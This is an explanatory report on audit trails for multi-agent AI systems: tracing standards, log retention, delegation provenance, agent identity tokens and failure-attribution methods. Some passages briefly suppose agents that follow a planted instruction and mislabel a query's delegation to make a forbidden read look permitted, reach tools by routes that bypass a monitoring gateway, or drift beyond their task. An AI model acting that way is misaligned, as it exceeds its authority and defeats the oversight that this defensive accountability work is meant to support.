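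The changes affect anyone who searches old traces. The field for a model's provider used to be "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name", and the fields for token counts also have new names. OpenTelemetry has told developers of instrumentation based on version 1.36.0 or earlier not to change the version they emit by default, so users have to switch to the latest version themselves. Within one company, the database agent might therefore use the old names and the notification agent the new ones, and a search for either set would find only part of the run.

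TrueFoundry adds that using the same method to transmit traces doesn't guarantee that teams agree on what the traces mean. For example, two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data but describe the same model call differently.

### From AgentOps to AgentTrace

In 2024, before the standard took shape, *AgentOps* by Liming Dong, Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu surveyed 17 observability tools and proposed a set of span types to describe what agent traces commonly contain. AlSayyad and colleagues list these as spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and language models. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because agent products and the OpenTelemetry fields have changed considerably since then.

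AlSayyad and colleagues argue that earlier tools mostly recorded one aspect of an agent at a time. AgentTrace combines three, which they call surfaces:

- **Operational:** the agent's function calls, with summaries of their arguments and results, their duration and any errors.
- **Cognitive:** prompts, the model's answers, and any reasoning, plans or confidence estimates that the software can extract from them.
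- **Contextual:** the agent's dealings with outside systems, such as web addresses, database queries, the number of rows returned and file operations.

Every record has a trace identifier, a span identifier, a precise time and a label for its surface, so an engineer can follow a plan from the model's text to the resulting database query.

The contextual surface would probably help most in the email case. A query for departmental totals should return about one row per department. If the company has eight departments and the span shows 412 rows, the engineer knows that the query went wrong without opening anyone's personnel record. Engineers can sometimes identify a fault from counts and other descriptive data, which expose much less private information than full contents.

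The cognitive surface is harder to interpret. AgentTrace looks for reasoning between special markers, in tagged text and in structured fields labelled "plan" or "reflection". If the provider doesn't return the model's reasoning, there may be nothing to extract. Even when it does, what the model writes before an action may be an incomplete or misleading explanation of that action. An investigator could use the text as a lead, but would still need the tool call to establish what the agent did.

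AgentTrace checks each entry's format as it writes it, and its logs are append-only. AlSayyad and colleagues describe no hashes or signatures, so its logs would reach level 1 at most on Nian and colleagues' scale. They would fall to level 0 if an engineer could open the local file and edit it undetected. The paper reports no measurements of how much AgentTrace slows an agent down or how many actions it misses. Its claim of low overhead is based on the design, in which a successful call produces two events and the export happens in the background.

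### What LangSmith and Langfuse keep

Commercial platforms have made different choices from OpenTelemetry. LangChain's LangSmith logs all traces by default. The traces can include inputs and outputs, but developers can hide these or mask parts of them before the data is sent to LangSmith. Langfuse also collects every trace unless a developer lowers the sampling rate.

LangChain explains LangSmith's data retention periods and limits, and Langfuse's *Data Retention* does the same for its platform.

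| | LangSmith | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|
| Traces kept by default | All | All |
| Sampling | Developers choose a rate from 0 to 1, or turn tracing off for particular requests | Developers choose a rate from 0 to 1, which keeps or drops whole traces |
| Retention | Base tier of 14 days; extended tier of up to 180 days for new traces of hosted customers | Set for each project, with a minimum of 3 days, on some plans |
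| Keeping data for longer | Inputs and outputs copied to a dataset do not expire | Scheduled export to outside cloud storage; dataset items remain |
| Deletion | Automatic at expiry, or through the API; permanent | Automatic each night for expired data; permanent |

At a sampling rate of 0.2, Langfuse would record about one run in five, so the email case would have an 80 per cent chance of not being recorded. LangChain distinguishes sampling from conditional tracing, in which developers set rules for which requests to record. A company could set a rule to record every run with access to the email tool. But LangChain also suggests turning tracing off for sensitive data and for customers who don't allow their data to be retained, and those may be the runs that someone later complains about.

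An investigation can also fail because the trace has already been deleted. LangSmith's base retention period was 14 days in March 2026, and support staff can't restore a deleted trace, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* A complaint made three weeks after the email would therefore come too late. LangSmith may keep some metadata indefinitely for billing and analytics, so the company could still see graphs of its past activity after the text of the email was gone.

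An automation rule can move a trace to the extended tier if any span in it matches, so a company could keep every run that called the email tool. Until September 2026, the extended tier kept traces for 400 days by default. The new maximum for hosted LangSmith customers is 180 days, which is at least a day short of six calendar months. If the AI Act's six-month minimum applied to a company's agents, the company would need another copy of the traces.

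Traces can also lose spans when a system is very busy or operates for a long time. LangSmith rejects spans (which it calls "runs") beyond the first 25,000 in a trace. It also rejects data when a customer exceeds its per-minute or hourly limits. LangChain's software resends data rejected for exceeding these limits, but LangChain warns that the retries can run out if the backlog is large enough. In either case, the missing spans would come from the system's busiest periods, when an agent stuck in a loop might be doing the most damage.

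LangChain's documentation is unclear about whether customers can edit recorded runs. A support page states that a run becomes immutable after the request that completes it, but *Update a run* describes a call that changes selected fields of a run. An auditor would have to test whether the service rejects such a call once a run is complete.

According to LangChain, customers can delete up to 1,000 traces per request by ID, or delete every trace in a workspace that matches a given piece of metadata. Companies need this to comply with privacy law, for instance when a former employee asks them to erase her data. But a log doesn't reach even level 1 on the integrity scale if the customer can delete entries, whether or not the remaining entries are immutable.

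Langfuse's retention policy also deletes data permanently, but Langfuse can copy traces to outside storage on a recurring schedule. A company could put those copies under the control of its audit department instead of its developers. Edits made before each export would still go unnoticed.

### Is observability enough?

Tracing tools can already capture prompts, tool calls, errors and timing, so some engineers might reasonably ask why agents need a separate kind of audit record.

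Nian and colleagues reject this view. In their comparison of earlier work, they give observability at least partial credit for action recoverability, lifecycle coverage and policy checkability, and none for responsibility attribution or evidence integrity. But they base this rating only on what one paper, the 2024 survey by Dong, Lu and Zhu, explicitly specifies. Dong, Lu and Zhu write, in a passage Nian and colleagues quote, that they may have missed some links and interactions between steps. The rating is weak evidence about products in late 2026, some of which have guardrail spans, optional details about users and at least a stated rule against changing completed entries.

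If a company used tracing as well as it could, it would keep every trace, record all contents, write a span for each guardrail decision and add a custom field for the approver's name and position. The record of the email case would contain the query results, both drafts, the reason for the block and the approval. An auditor could tell whether a manager had approved the email and compare the attachment with the database rows.

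This would satisfy much of what the first three conditions require, so the claim that observability can't support an audit is too strong. But someone has to deliberately turn on content recording, leave sampling off, put the instrumentation where it also captures blocked calls, and bring approvals from a chat service into the trace.

Responsibility is harder to add to a trace. Parent links would show that the orchestrator started the notification agent, but not whether the orchestrator had the authority to share personnel records. The order of the spans also does not establish which agent's mistake caused the disclosure.

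To protect the record's integrity, the company would need to store it differently. Engineers who investigate slow services rarely need to prove to an outsider that nobody has edited a span, so there has been little reason for ordinary tracing tools to sign each entry. That proof matters more after a complaint about the email, because the developers who manage the tracing system might also be the people whose work is under investigation.

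## Can a trace show on whose authority an agent acted?

To tell whether an agent exceeded its authority, an investigator needs to know whose permission covered each step in a trace. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco, argue that ordinary logs and traces omit this information and that nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

### Why authority and causality differ

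A single delegation can cover actions that have no causal connection. For example, a standing instruction to send monthly figures produces a separate trace each month. One trace can also contain actions under two delegations, as when the orchestrator has broad permission from the employee but lets the database agent read only departmental totals.

Mishra and Sharad therefore describe an agent's work with two graphs. The execution graph links events by cause, as a trace does. The authority graph links each delegation to any further delegation an agent creates from it. A separate relation, which ordinary records lack, pairs every event with the delegation under which the agent acted.

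### One log with two possible histories

Suppose a manager gives the same agent two tasks. For a payroll check, it may read personnel rows but may not send anything. For a statistics report, it may email a file of departmental totals to a consultant but may not read personnel rows. One afternoon the logs show six events:

| Event | Tool | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | Read the payroll calendar | A |
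| 2 | Files | Open the departmental totals | B |
| 3 | Database | Read the salary bands | A |
| 4 | Email | Look up the consultant's address | B |
| 5 | Database | Read individual personnel rows | B |
| 6 | Email | Send the report | B |

If each trace belongs to one task, events 1 and 3 were part of the payroll check and the rest were part of the statistics report, so the agent had no permission for event 5. If all the database work was for payroll, event 5 was permitted, and it might appear in trace B because the harness retried an unfinished payroll query while the agent was preparing the report. The log is the same in both cases, so an investigator can't tell from it which one happened. Adding the manager's name to each entry wouldn't help, because the manager authorised both tasks.

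Mishra and Sharad's six-event example contains a slip. They assign events to delegations once by trace and once by tool, but both methods pick out events 1, 3 and 6, so the two assignments don't differ. Moving event 6 to the second trace fixes the example. A later example in the paper does work, with five events, each with its own trace, across a document service and a chat service. An investigator could count one task by time, two by tool or five by trace.

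The general result doesn't depend on either example. Let E be the recorded events, C the causal links between them, and a the details logged with each event, such as the actor, the tool and the time. Let D be the set of delegations and R the relation that pairs delegations with events. The proposition is:

If a does not identify the delegation an event belongs to, two different relations, R and R′, can produce identical records (E, C, a).

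The proof has three steps:

1. Take any log with at least two events, and suppose there were two delegations, d₁ and d₂.
2. Choose two different groups of events, S and S′, neither of which is empty or contains the whole log. Under R, the events in S belong to d₁ and the others to d₂. Under R′, the events in S′ belong to d₁ and the others to d₂.
3. The logging software writes down E, C and a, and discards the relation. Its output is therefore the same for R and R′, and nobody can work back from the output to the right one.

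Mishra and Sharad call this non-identifiability. The result is nearly true by definition, because the proposition assumes that the records contain no delegation data and concludes that delegations can't be recovered from them. The proof also counts every assignment as possible, however implausible, so it shows only that the delegations can't be recovered with certainty. A real investigator could read the manager's instructions, and if the company had recorded the prompts, the text just before event 5 might make it fairly clear which task the agent was working on.

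Its practical value lies in what it implies about timing: the software has to record the delegation when the agent acts.

### Four requirements for the record

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if an investigator can find every event under a given delegation, including events under any delegations made from it, without matching records by time. This must be possible even when runs overlap, agents retry and several agents share the task. They derive four requirements and compare how well ordinary audit logs, OpenTelemetry and their own Common Information Model (CIM) meet them.

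| Requirement | Audit logs | OpenTelemetry | CIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event has a lasting delegation identifier | No; entries name only the actor | Partly; a span can carry one, but no rule defines it | Yes |
| The record keeps authority apart from causality | No | No; the trace is the unit of analysis | Yes |
| The record preserves lineage when an agent passes authority on | No | No | Yes |
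| Tools share common names for actions and resources | Partly; names depend on the tool | Partly; spans have no fixed set of verbs | Yes |

The people who wrote the requirements also designed CIM to meet them, so its perfect score is unsurprising. The comparison is more useful for finding gaps in the other two.

Lineage matters most when an agent starts helpers. If the database agent hands part of the payroll check to another agent, CIM can give that work its own delegation, linked to the manager's original one. A search for the original then also returns the helper's actions, even if the helper ran on another system and produced an unconnected trace. However, CIM's schema makes this link optional, so an investigator may be unable to tell an original delegation from one whose link nobody recorded.

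The common action names start with four verbs: read, write, share and invoke. Optional labels show how sensitive a resource is and whether it went outside the company. An investigator could then find everything the agent shared externally under the statistics delegation with one search, even though the email, chat and file services all use different names for sharing.

### Why another identifier isn't enough

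Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why putting a session or task identifier on each event isn't enough to show on whose authority an agent acted. Agents on different systems start separate sessions, retries can create several sessions for one delegation, and a flat identifier doesn't show that one grant of authority came from another.

A delegation identifier would be better, and OpenTelemetry can already carry one as a custom field. But the field alone doesn't determine who may create identifiers. An agent that had followed a planted instruction could label its query with the payroll delegation and make a forbidden read look permitted. A missing identifier could mean either that nobody delegated the action or that the software failed to record the delegation.

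CIM deals with both problems through a gateway, which is software that sits between the agents and their tools. For each tool call, the gateway:

- creates or checks the delegation identifier and ties it to a person or service whose identity it has verified
- passes the identifier on to later calls and to helper agents
- translates the tool's name for the action into one of the common verbs
- marks the event as "unbound/unknown" if the delegation is missing

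The gateway treats labels that the agent supplies as untrusted hints. Mishra and Sharad say that CIM records can travel over OpenTelemetry, so their objection isn't to its format. A company could keep its tracing system and add these rules.

With this information, a program can also check whether an agent is gradually going beyond its task. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer database, reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a broad chat channel. The program would compare the later actions with the early ones and raise an alert at the pay table or the post, unless the record contained a new approval. It couldn't distinguish between a planted instruction, a mistake and a sensible change of plan.

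CIM doesn't need prompts or message contents, which limits the privacy risk but also the evidence. In the email case, its records could show that the notification agent shared something externally under the employee's delegation, but not that the email contained private rows. The gateway also doesn't record any action that bypasses it. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the tools that appear in the records with a list of all the tools the agents can use. If a tool has no entries, agents might be reaching it by another route.

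### How well the model performed

Mishra and Sharad tested the idea in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. One workflow read from several tools in parallel and then combined the results, another passed authority between several agents, and the last involved many retries and changes of plan. Depending on the tool, 60 to 80 per cent of events had a trace identifier.

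The evaluation compared CIM with three ways of guessing which events belonged together. The first used traces, falling back on session or task identifiers where no trace was available. The second grouped events that happened within a set time of each other, and the third combined traces, time, user, agent and tool. The table gives the median share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

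| Workflow | Traces | Time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

Traces did very badly in two workflows because a single delegation was scattered over many unconnected pieces, with a median of 35 for parallel reads and 55 for retries. In the workflow with several agents, traces usually recovered everything because each delegation produced a single connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence of their set-up. The experiment therefore barely tested the case in which helper agents break up a trace, although that case is central to their argument about multi-agent systems.

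The combined method scores 1 in the table, but the measure doesn't penalize including events from other delegations, so a method that put the entire log into one group would also score 1. The paper's second measure, ambiguity, counts the groupings that fit the same records. The combined method's median ambiguity was 1,543 for parallel reads, 107,718 for several agents and 1,107 for retries. Traces had a median of 1 throughout, even where they recovered almost nothing, so low ambiguity doesn't mean that a grouping is right.

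The paper's text also contradicts its results table. The text attributes a median ambiguity of 10,856 in the multi-agent workflow to traces, and a 5th-percentile recovery of 0.79 for parallel reads to the combined method. The table lists both figures under the time method. If the table is correct, the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that the combined method misses events in its worst cases.

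CIM scored perfectly on both measures by construction, because the gateway had recorded the right answer for each event it covered. The gateway covered about 80 per cent of tool calls in the simulation. The experiment therefore shows how inaccurate guessing can be under conditions chosen for the simulation, but not how well CIM would work in a company.

In a smaller test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, CIM added 247 bytes to an average event of 341 bytes and delayed 95 per cent of calls by no more than 0.29 milliseconds. Searches ran at about the same speed as before but were simpler to write, with one to three operations instead of six to 14. Mishra and Sharad counted these operations themselves and did not time any analysts at work.

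### What a delegation token proves

CIM assumes that the gateway can verify who granted the authority. Many agents log in as the person they work for, which makes verification impossible. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, compares the practice to giving someone else your password. The agent's actions then appear in every log under the person's name, so an investigator can't tell which of them was responsible. The foundation's members report seeing this at private equity firms, where AI assistants log in to document and email systems.

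Most proposed remedies build on OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. The application receives a token, which it presents to gain access and which usually limits what it may do. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an extension of OAuth, stable since 2020, that can put two identities in one token. The field "sub" names the person who delegated the task, and "act" names the agent.

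*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version with three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and may also describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service checks all three before granting access.

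In the email case, the employee's token could carry the rule that the database agent may read only departmental totals, and the database would enforce it. This works only if someone sets the right limits. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a user's plain-language instructions into formal access rules for the user to approve. They acknowledge that the model might mistranslate the instructions and that users might miss the error.

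When one agent passes work to another, the second agent would list in a structured form the permissions it assumes it has, for the user or the first agent to approve. It would also return a receipt of its actions and the resources it used. The receipt would help an investigator, but the second agent writes it and might leave something out if it is faulty.

A valid delegation token proves that a particular person gave a particular agent certain permissions for a certain time, but not whether or how the agent used them. If the notification agent had permission to email the named recipient, its token would be equally valid whether the message contained eight departmental totals or 412 personnel rows. South and colleagues make it optional for the token to include an address where services can log the agent's actions. They also use "auditability" to mean that people can check whether credentials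 and claims are unaltered, which is much narrower than having enough records to judge what an agent did.

Nian and colleagues similarly distinguish authenticated delegation, which addresses who may act, from the largely open problem of tracing who caused an outcome. But the two kinds of evidence can be combined. A gateway could check the employee's token, create a delegation identifier from it and attach that identifier to each action. The investigator could then compare what the employee permitted with what the agent did.

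Permission doesn't determine who is legally responsible either. South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, the doctrine that a person or company can be liable for an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. Courts developed it for human agents, and how it applies to AI agents is uncertain. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, but the judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. A company might likewise be liable for its agent's email even if the token showed the agent had exceeded its permission.

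### Agent identity standards and products in 2026

*AI Identity* (2026) found in April that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way verify the chain back to the original person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding agent identities and delegation chains to the OpenID Foundation's sign-in standard, but despite its title it is one person's proposal, not an official standard.

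The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in the early stages of planning a project on agent identity and authorisation. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to handle delegation, make agents' logs tamper-proof and tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation. They listed existing standards the project might use, including OAuth and MCP. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it wouldn't at first help a company whose agents delegate to an unknown party's agents.

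The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

Vendors are adding identity and delegation controls before the standards are ready. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, September 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Ping Identity, which sells login and access software, describes the life of an agent's identity as "delegation-linked, fully auditable". A link to a delegation would help establish who was responsible, but an auditor would still need a separate record of what the agent did.

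The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, has come closest to joining permission and action in one record. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF to hold a session towards forming a group on the subject, because logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture only part of what happened. The IETF declined on 6 July, but *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reported on 1 December that a session did go ahead at its later meeting in San Francisco.

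Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a design in the draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The design keeps separate records of conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in what an agent may do. A shared trace identifier links these records, so an investigator could reconstruct which permissions were in force when the agent acted. The draft is their own proposal and is not an IETF standard.

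The draft's sample action record would only partly settle which of the manager's two tasks event 5 belonged to. It identifies the user and the agent, who are the same for both tasks, but not the grant itself. It also lists the agent's permissions and links to the request that prompted the action, and either might distinguish the tasks. If that link were missing or wrong, two grants with identical permissions would be harder to tell apart. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a future format should tie each action to the token that authorised it, which could solve this problem.

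According to Flanagan, the IETF meeting also debated what an agent's identity refers to, including the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If ten copies of the notification agent are running and the log records only the software's name, an investigator can't tell which copy sent the email.

Better identification can also reduce users' privacy. Flanagan warns that identifiers could let different services link a person's activities, and that an agent's instructions may reveal more than ordinary browsing does, such as a medical condition or a job search that an employer doesn't know about. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the chain so that only chosen auditors can read it. South and colleagues see a similar risk in OpenID sign-in, because the company that handles the logins could track a user's agents across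 services.

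## Can a record show which agent caused a failure?

In the email case, the notification agent sent the email, but the database agent's query may have been the mistake that caused the disclosure. The team that gave the database agent access to the personnel records, or the approver, may be accountable for it.

A trace can usually show which agent made a tool call, but who is accountable for that call depends on delegations, company rules and the law. Finding the agent whose error led to a failure is a separate task, which researchers call failure attribution. It requires judging what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which even a complete log doesn't record.

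### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed failure attribution as a research problem and introduced a standard test for it, Who&When. The test contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer real-world questions, from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their 126 logs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose agents browse the web and open files, and have up to 130 steps each.

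Three experts read the logs and named the faulty agent and the step where it went wrong. This took about 84 hours in total, and before discussing their labels, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to a language model, mainly GPT-4o, using three methods. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it picked as containing the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

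| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The benchmark's headline results, 53.5 per cent for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps, come from different methods. The method that was best at identifying agents did worse than chance at identifying steps.

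Although all three methods were often wrong about individual logs, they correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One logs. That could help a company decide which agent to improve first, but it wouldn't show what caused a particular email.

### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can be wrong about the step but right about the agent, because an agent usually acts several times in a run. In the email case, the notification agent writes two drafts and calls the email tool twice. If one of these four steps was the mistake, choosing any of them would identify the right agent.

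Errors also have consequences that look like errors themselves. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the orchestrator wrongly reported that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps around the missing file. Instead of this error, the paper's diagnostic tool selected a safety block at step 51, a late result of that mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain of events, such as the submission of the final answer.

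Long logs make the cause of a failure harder to find. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, step accuracy fell to almost zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) explains that the steps an investigator needs to compare often belong to different agents and are separated by unrelated work, and that agents repeat or paraphrase the same content as they pass it on.

Some mistakes may not be recorded. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that many commercial models don't reveal their reasoning, so an error could occur in that reasoning and become visible only several steps later.

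### The best results of 2026

AgentRx, a tool built by Barke and colleagues, writes rules, called constraints, based on the descriptions of the agents' tools, any policy document and the run so far. It tests each step in the log against these constraints, using code where possible and a language model otherwise, and lists every violation with the evidence. A language model then uses this list to pick the first failure from which the run did not recover. In the email case, a constraint on how many rows a query for totals may return would point to the database query.

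Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs by hand and compared GPT-5 with AgentRx against GPT-5 reading the log alone. The table gives the best AgentRx configuration for each set of runs.

| Runs | Median length | Correct step, model alone (%) | Correct step, AgentRx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Magentic-One | 33 steps | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 steps | 51.9 | 61.5 |
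| Cloud incident response | 3 steps | 80.2 | 82.5 |

AgentRx named the right agent in 71.2 per cent of the Magentic-One runs and 82.5 per cent of the cloud incidents. The cloud score is high largely because the logs are short, and the best configuration there used only a checklist of failure types, without the constraints. A cheaper version cost 18 US cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the model alone. A human annotator needed at least 20 minutes per run.

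Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, works backwards from the final result. It links steps by following handoffs between agents and numbers, identifiers and quotations that recur across steps, then gives the model a condensed record of the linked steps. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it identified the right agent in 69.6 per cent of the Who&When logs and the right step in 46.2 per cent, compared with 65.8 and 28.3 per cent when the same model read the whole log at once. The difference in step accuracy was much larger on the longer Magentic-One logs, where CoLFA scored 32.8 per cent and reading the whole log scored 3.5 per cent.

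*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports slightly higher figures, 72.3 per cent for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps, using a method that filters the log first. Its set-up differs from that of Luo and colleagues, so the figures don't show which method is better.

Very long runs remain difficult. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. With two less expensive models, it found the exact step in 21.8 and 23.6 per cent of the runs, and came within five steps in about a third. An investigator could use such a prediction to decide where to start reading, but it would be weak evidence against a particular agent.

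### Injected errors and natural failures

Some of the highest published scores come from failures that researchers created on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. The labels are much more reliable than an expert's opinion because the researchers know which step they changed.

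However, an injected error may be easier to recognise than a natural one. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank steps by the words and character sequences in them. The program found the exact step in 90.9 per cent of 6,257 injected failures, but in only 27.1 per cent of 218 natural failures from a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Part of the gap may be because the logs of natural failures were about four times as long and the program had far fewer examples of them to learn from.

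Other results from the same paper suggest that the program was not checking whether each step was right. When Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words, the program still located 86.8 per cent of the injected errors. On agent software that it had not seen in training, it was correct 49.0 per cent of the time, no better than always naming the last step, which would have been correct for 49.4 per cent of the injected failures.

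*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that programs that never compare one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1 on each of the three benchmarks it examined. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures accuracy as the improvement over guessing from a step's position alone. A company choosing an attribution tool would benefit from making the same comparison on failures that occurred naturally in its own agents.

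### Changing one step to test for a cause

All these scores depend on what counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues use a counterfactual test, which asks how the run would have ended if one action had been different. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone replaces agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action. The mistake is a decisive error if:

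Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

The steps before the corrected step t stay the same, and the later steps change to fit the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In the email case, an engineer could replace the database agent's query with one for departmental totals and rerun the rest with a dummy email service. If the new email contained no private rows, the query was a decisive error. But the outcome would also have changed if the notification agent had removed the rows, or if the approver had opened the attachment and refused. The rule selects the query because it came first. Choosing the earliest error is a convention and doesn't show that the database agent deserves the most blame.

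When several agents err, a test that changes one action and leaves the other mistakes in place can fail to find any cause. Suppose the notification agent had also pasted private rows from an old file into the text of the email. Correcting only the query would leave the pasted rows, and correcting only the text would leave the attachment, so neither change would prevent the disclosure. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the later steps become correct as well. They would then blame only the database agent, although the notification agent's mistake was enough to disclose private data on its own.

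Omissions cause a similar problem, because if a checking agent should have stopped the email and did nothing, the log has no action to replace. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so an engineer may need many reruns to tell whether the correction changed the outcome.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled logs in which the same failure can have several defensible attributions.

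### Degrees of responsibility in AUDITA

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) goes further and calculates a degree of responsibility for each participant. The system it describes, AUDITA, is mainly for teams of robots directed by language models, but it can also analyse software agents. Every participant signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. A tamper-evident store keeps the messages, so an auditor can check who wrote each one, their order and whether any are missing.

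Someone then defines the bad outcome as a condition that software can test, such as "the email contained personnel rows". AUDITA works back from it as follows:

1. It collects the messages that led to the outcome and sets aside any whose intended effect never happened or never contributed. A command to a robot that was already locked would drop out here.
2. It looks for the smallest set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome. A required action that nobody took can be part of this set.
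3. It reruns the events with those changes, and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set amount.

The degree of responsibility for each action in the set is:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of actions in the set and |W| is the number of other facts that the test has to hold fixed. In the version of the email case with pasted rows, preventing the disclosure would have required correcting both the query and the text, so each agent would get 1/2. In the original version, a better query or a refusal by the approver would have been enough, so the database agent and the approver would each get 1. The degrees are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

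AUDITA doesn't find a participant culpable for a high degree alone; it also checks whether the participant broke a duty that someone had registered in advance. If the database agent had a duty to fetch only totals, it would be culpable, but an orchestrator that faithfully passed on the request would not be. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the events, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

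Du and Chen prove that AUDITA never finds a participant culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties. They also prove that no auditor limited to the record can catch every harmful wrong answer while clearing everyone who followed the rules, because an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake. Both results assume that nobody steals the signing keys. Complete findings of innocence also require all communication to go through the recorded channel. Exact reruns require fixed models and settings, so for a commercial model accessed over the internet, AUDITA can offer only statistical evidence from repeated reruns.

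### How AUDITA performed

The first test used a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. Du and Chen scored each method by the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, so lower is better. A language model that read the whole log and named one culprit scored 0.589. AUDITA scored 0.170 when it could see the correct answers and 0.159 when it couldn't.

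This comparison favours AUDITA because the "true" degrees of responsibility are based on the same definition that AUDITA uses. Under that definition, an agent that solved the problem and the agent that combined the answers were both responsible in 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, so a method that names only one agent can't score well. The paper reports this share as 95 to 98 per cent across three sets of incidents, but its count for one set, 43 out of 47, is 91 per cent.

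Du and Chen also built simulated robot accidents, using structures from 42 public accident records. AUDITA recovered exactly the responsibility they had assigned in each simulation. It identified no culprit in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models identified one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

To test corrupted records, Du and Chen made the same forgeries in AUDITA's signed record and in an unsigned copy:

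- **Forged messages:** these failed the signature check, so AUDITA's verdict did not change. On the unsigned copy, forgeries raised the error to 0.365 and led to a false finding against an innocent participant in all 450 trials.
- **Deleted messages:** AUDITA noticed every deletion and reported who had written the missing message. It then gave a range for the degree of responsibility, which contained the true value in all 450 trials. The error was at most 0.122.
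- **Insiders with valid keys:** an attacker arranged events so that a rule-following participant really did become a cause of the harm. This worked in all 600 incidents, but AUDITA never found the victim culpable, and it named the attacker each time.

These tests support the claim that forged evidence doesn't change the verdict, but not that a company's agents would record enough to reach one. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded channel, AUDITA missed 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not wrongly assign responsibility to any agent as a result. The computation also doubles with each additional candidate action, and analysing about eight candidates takes a second.

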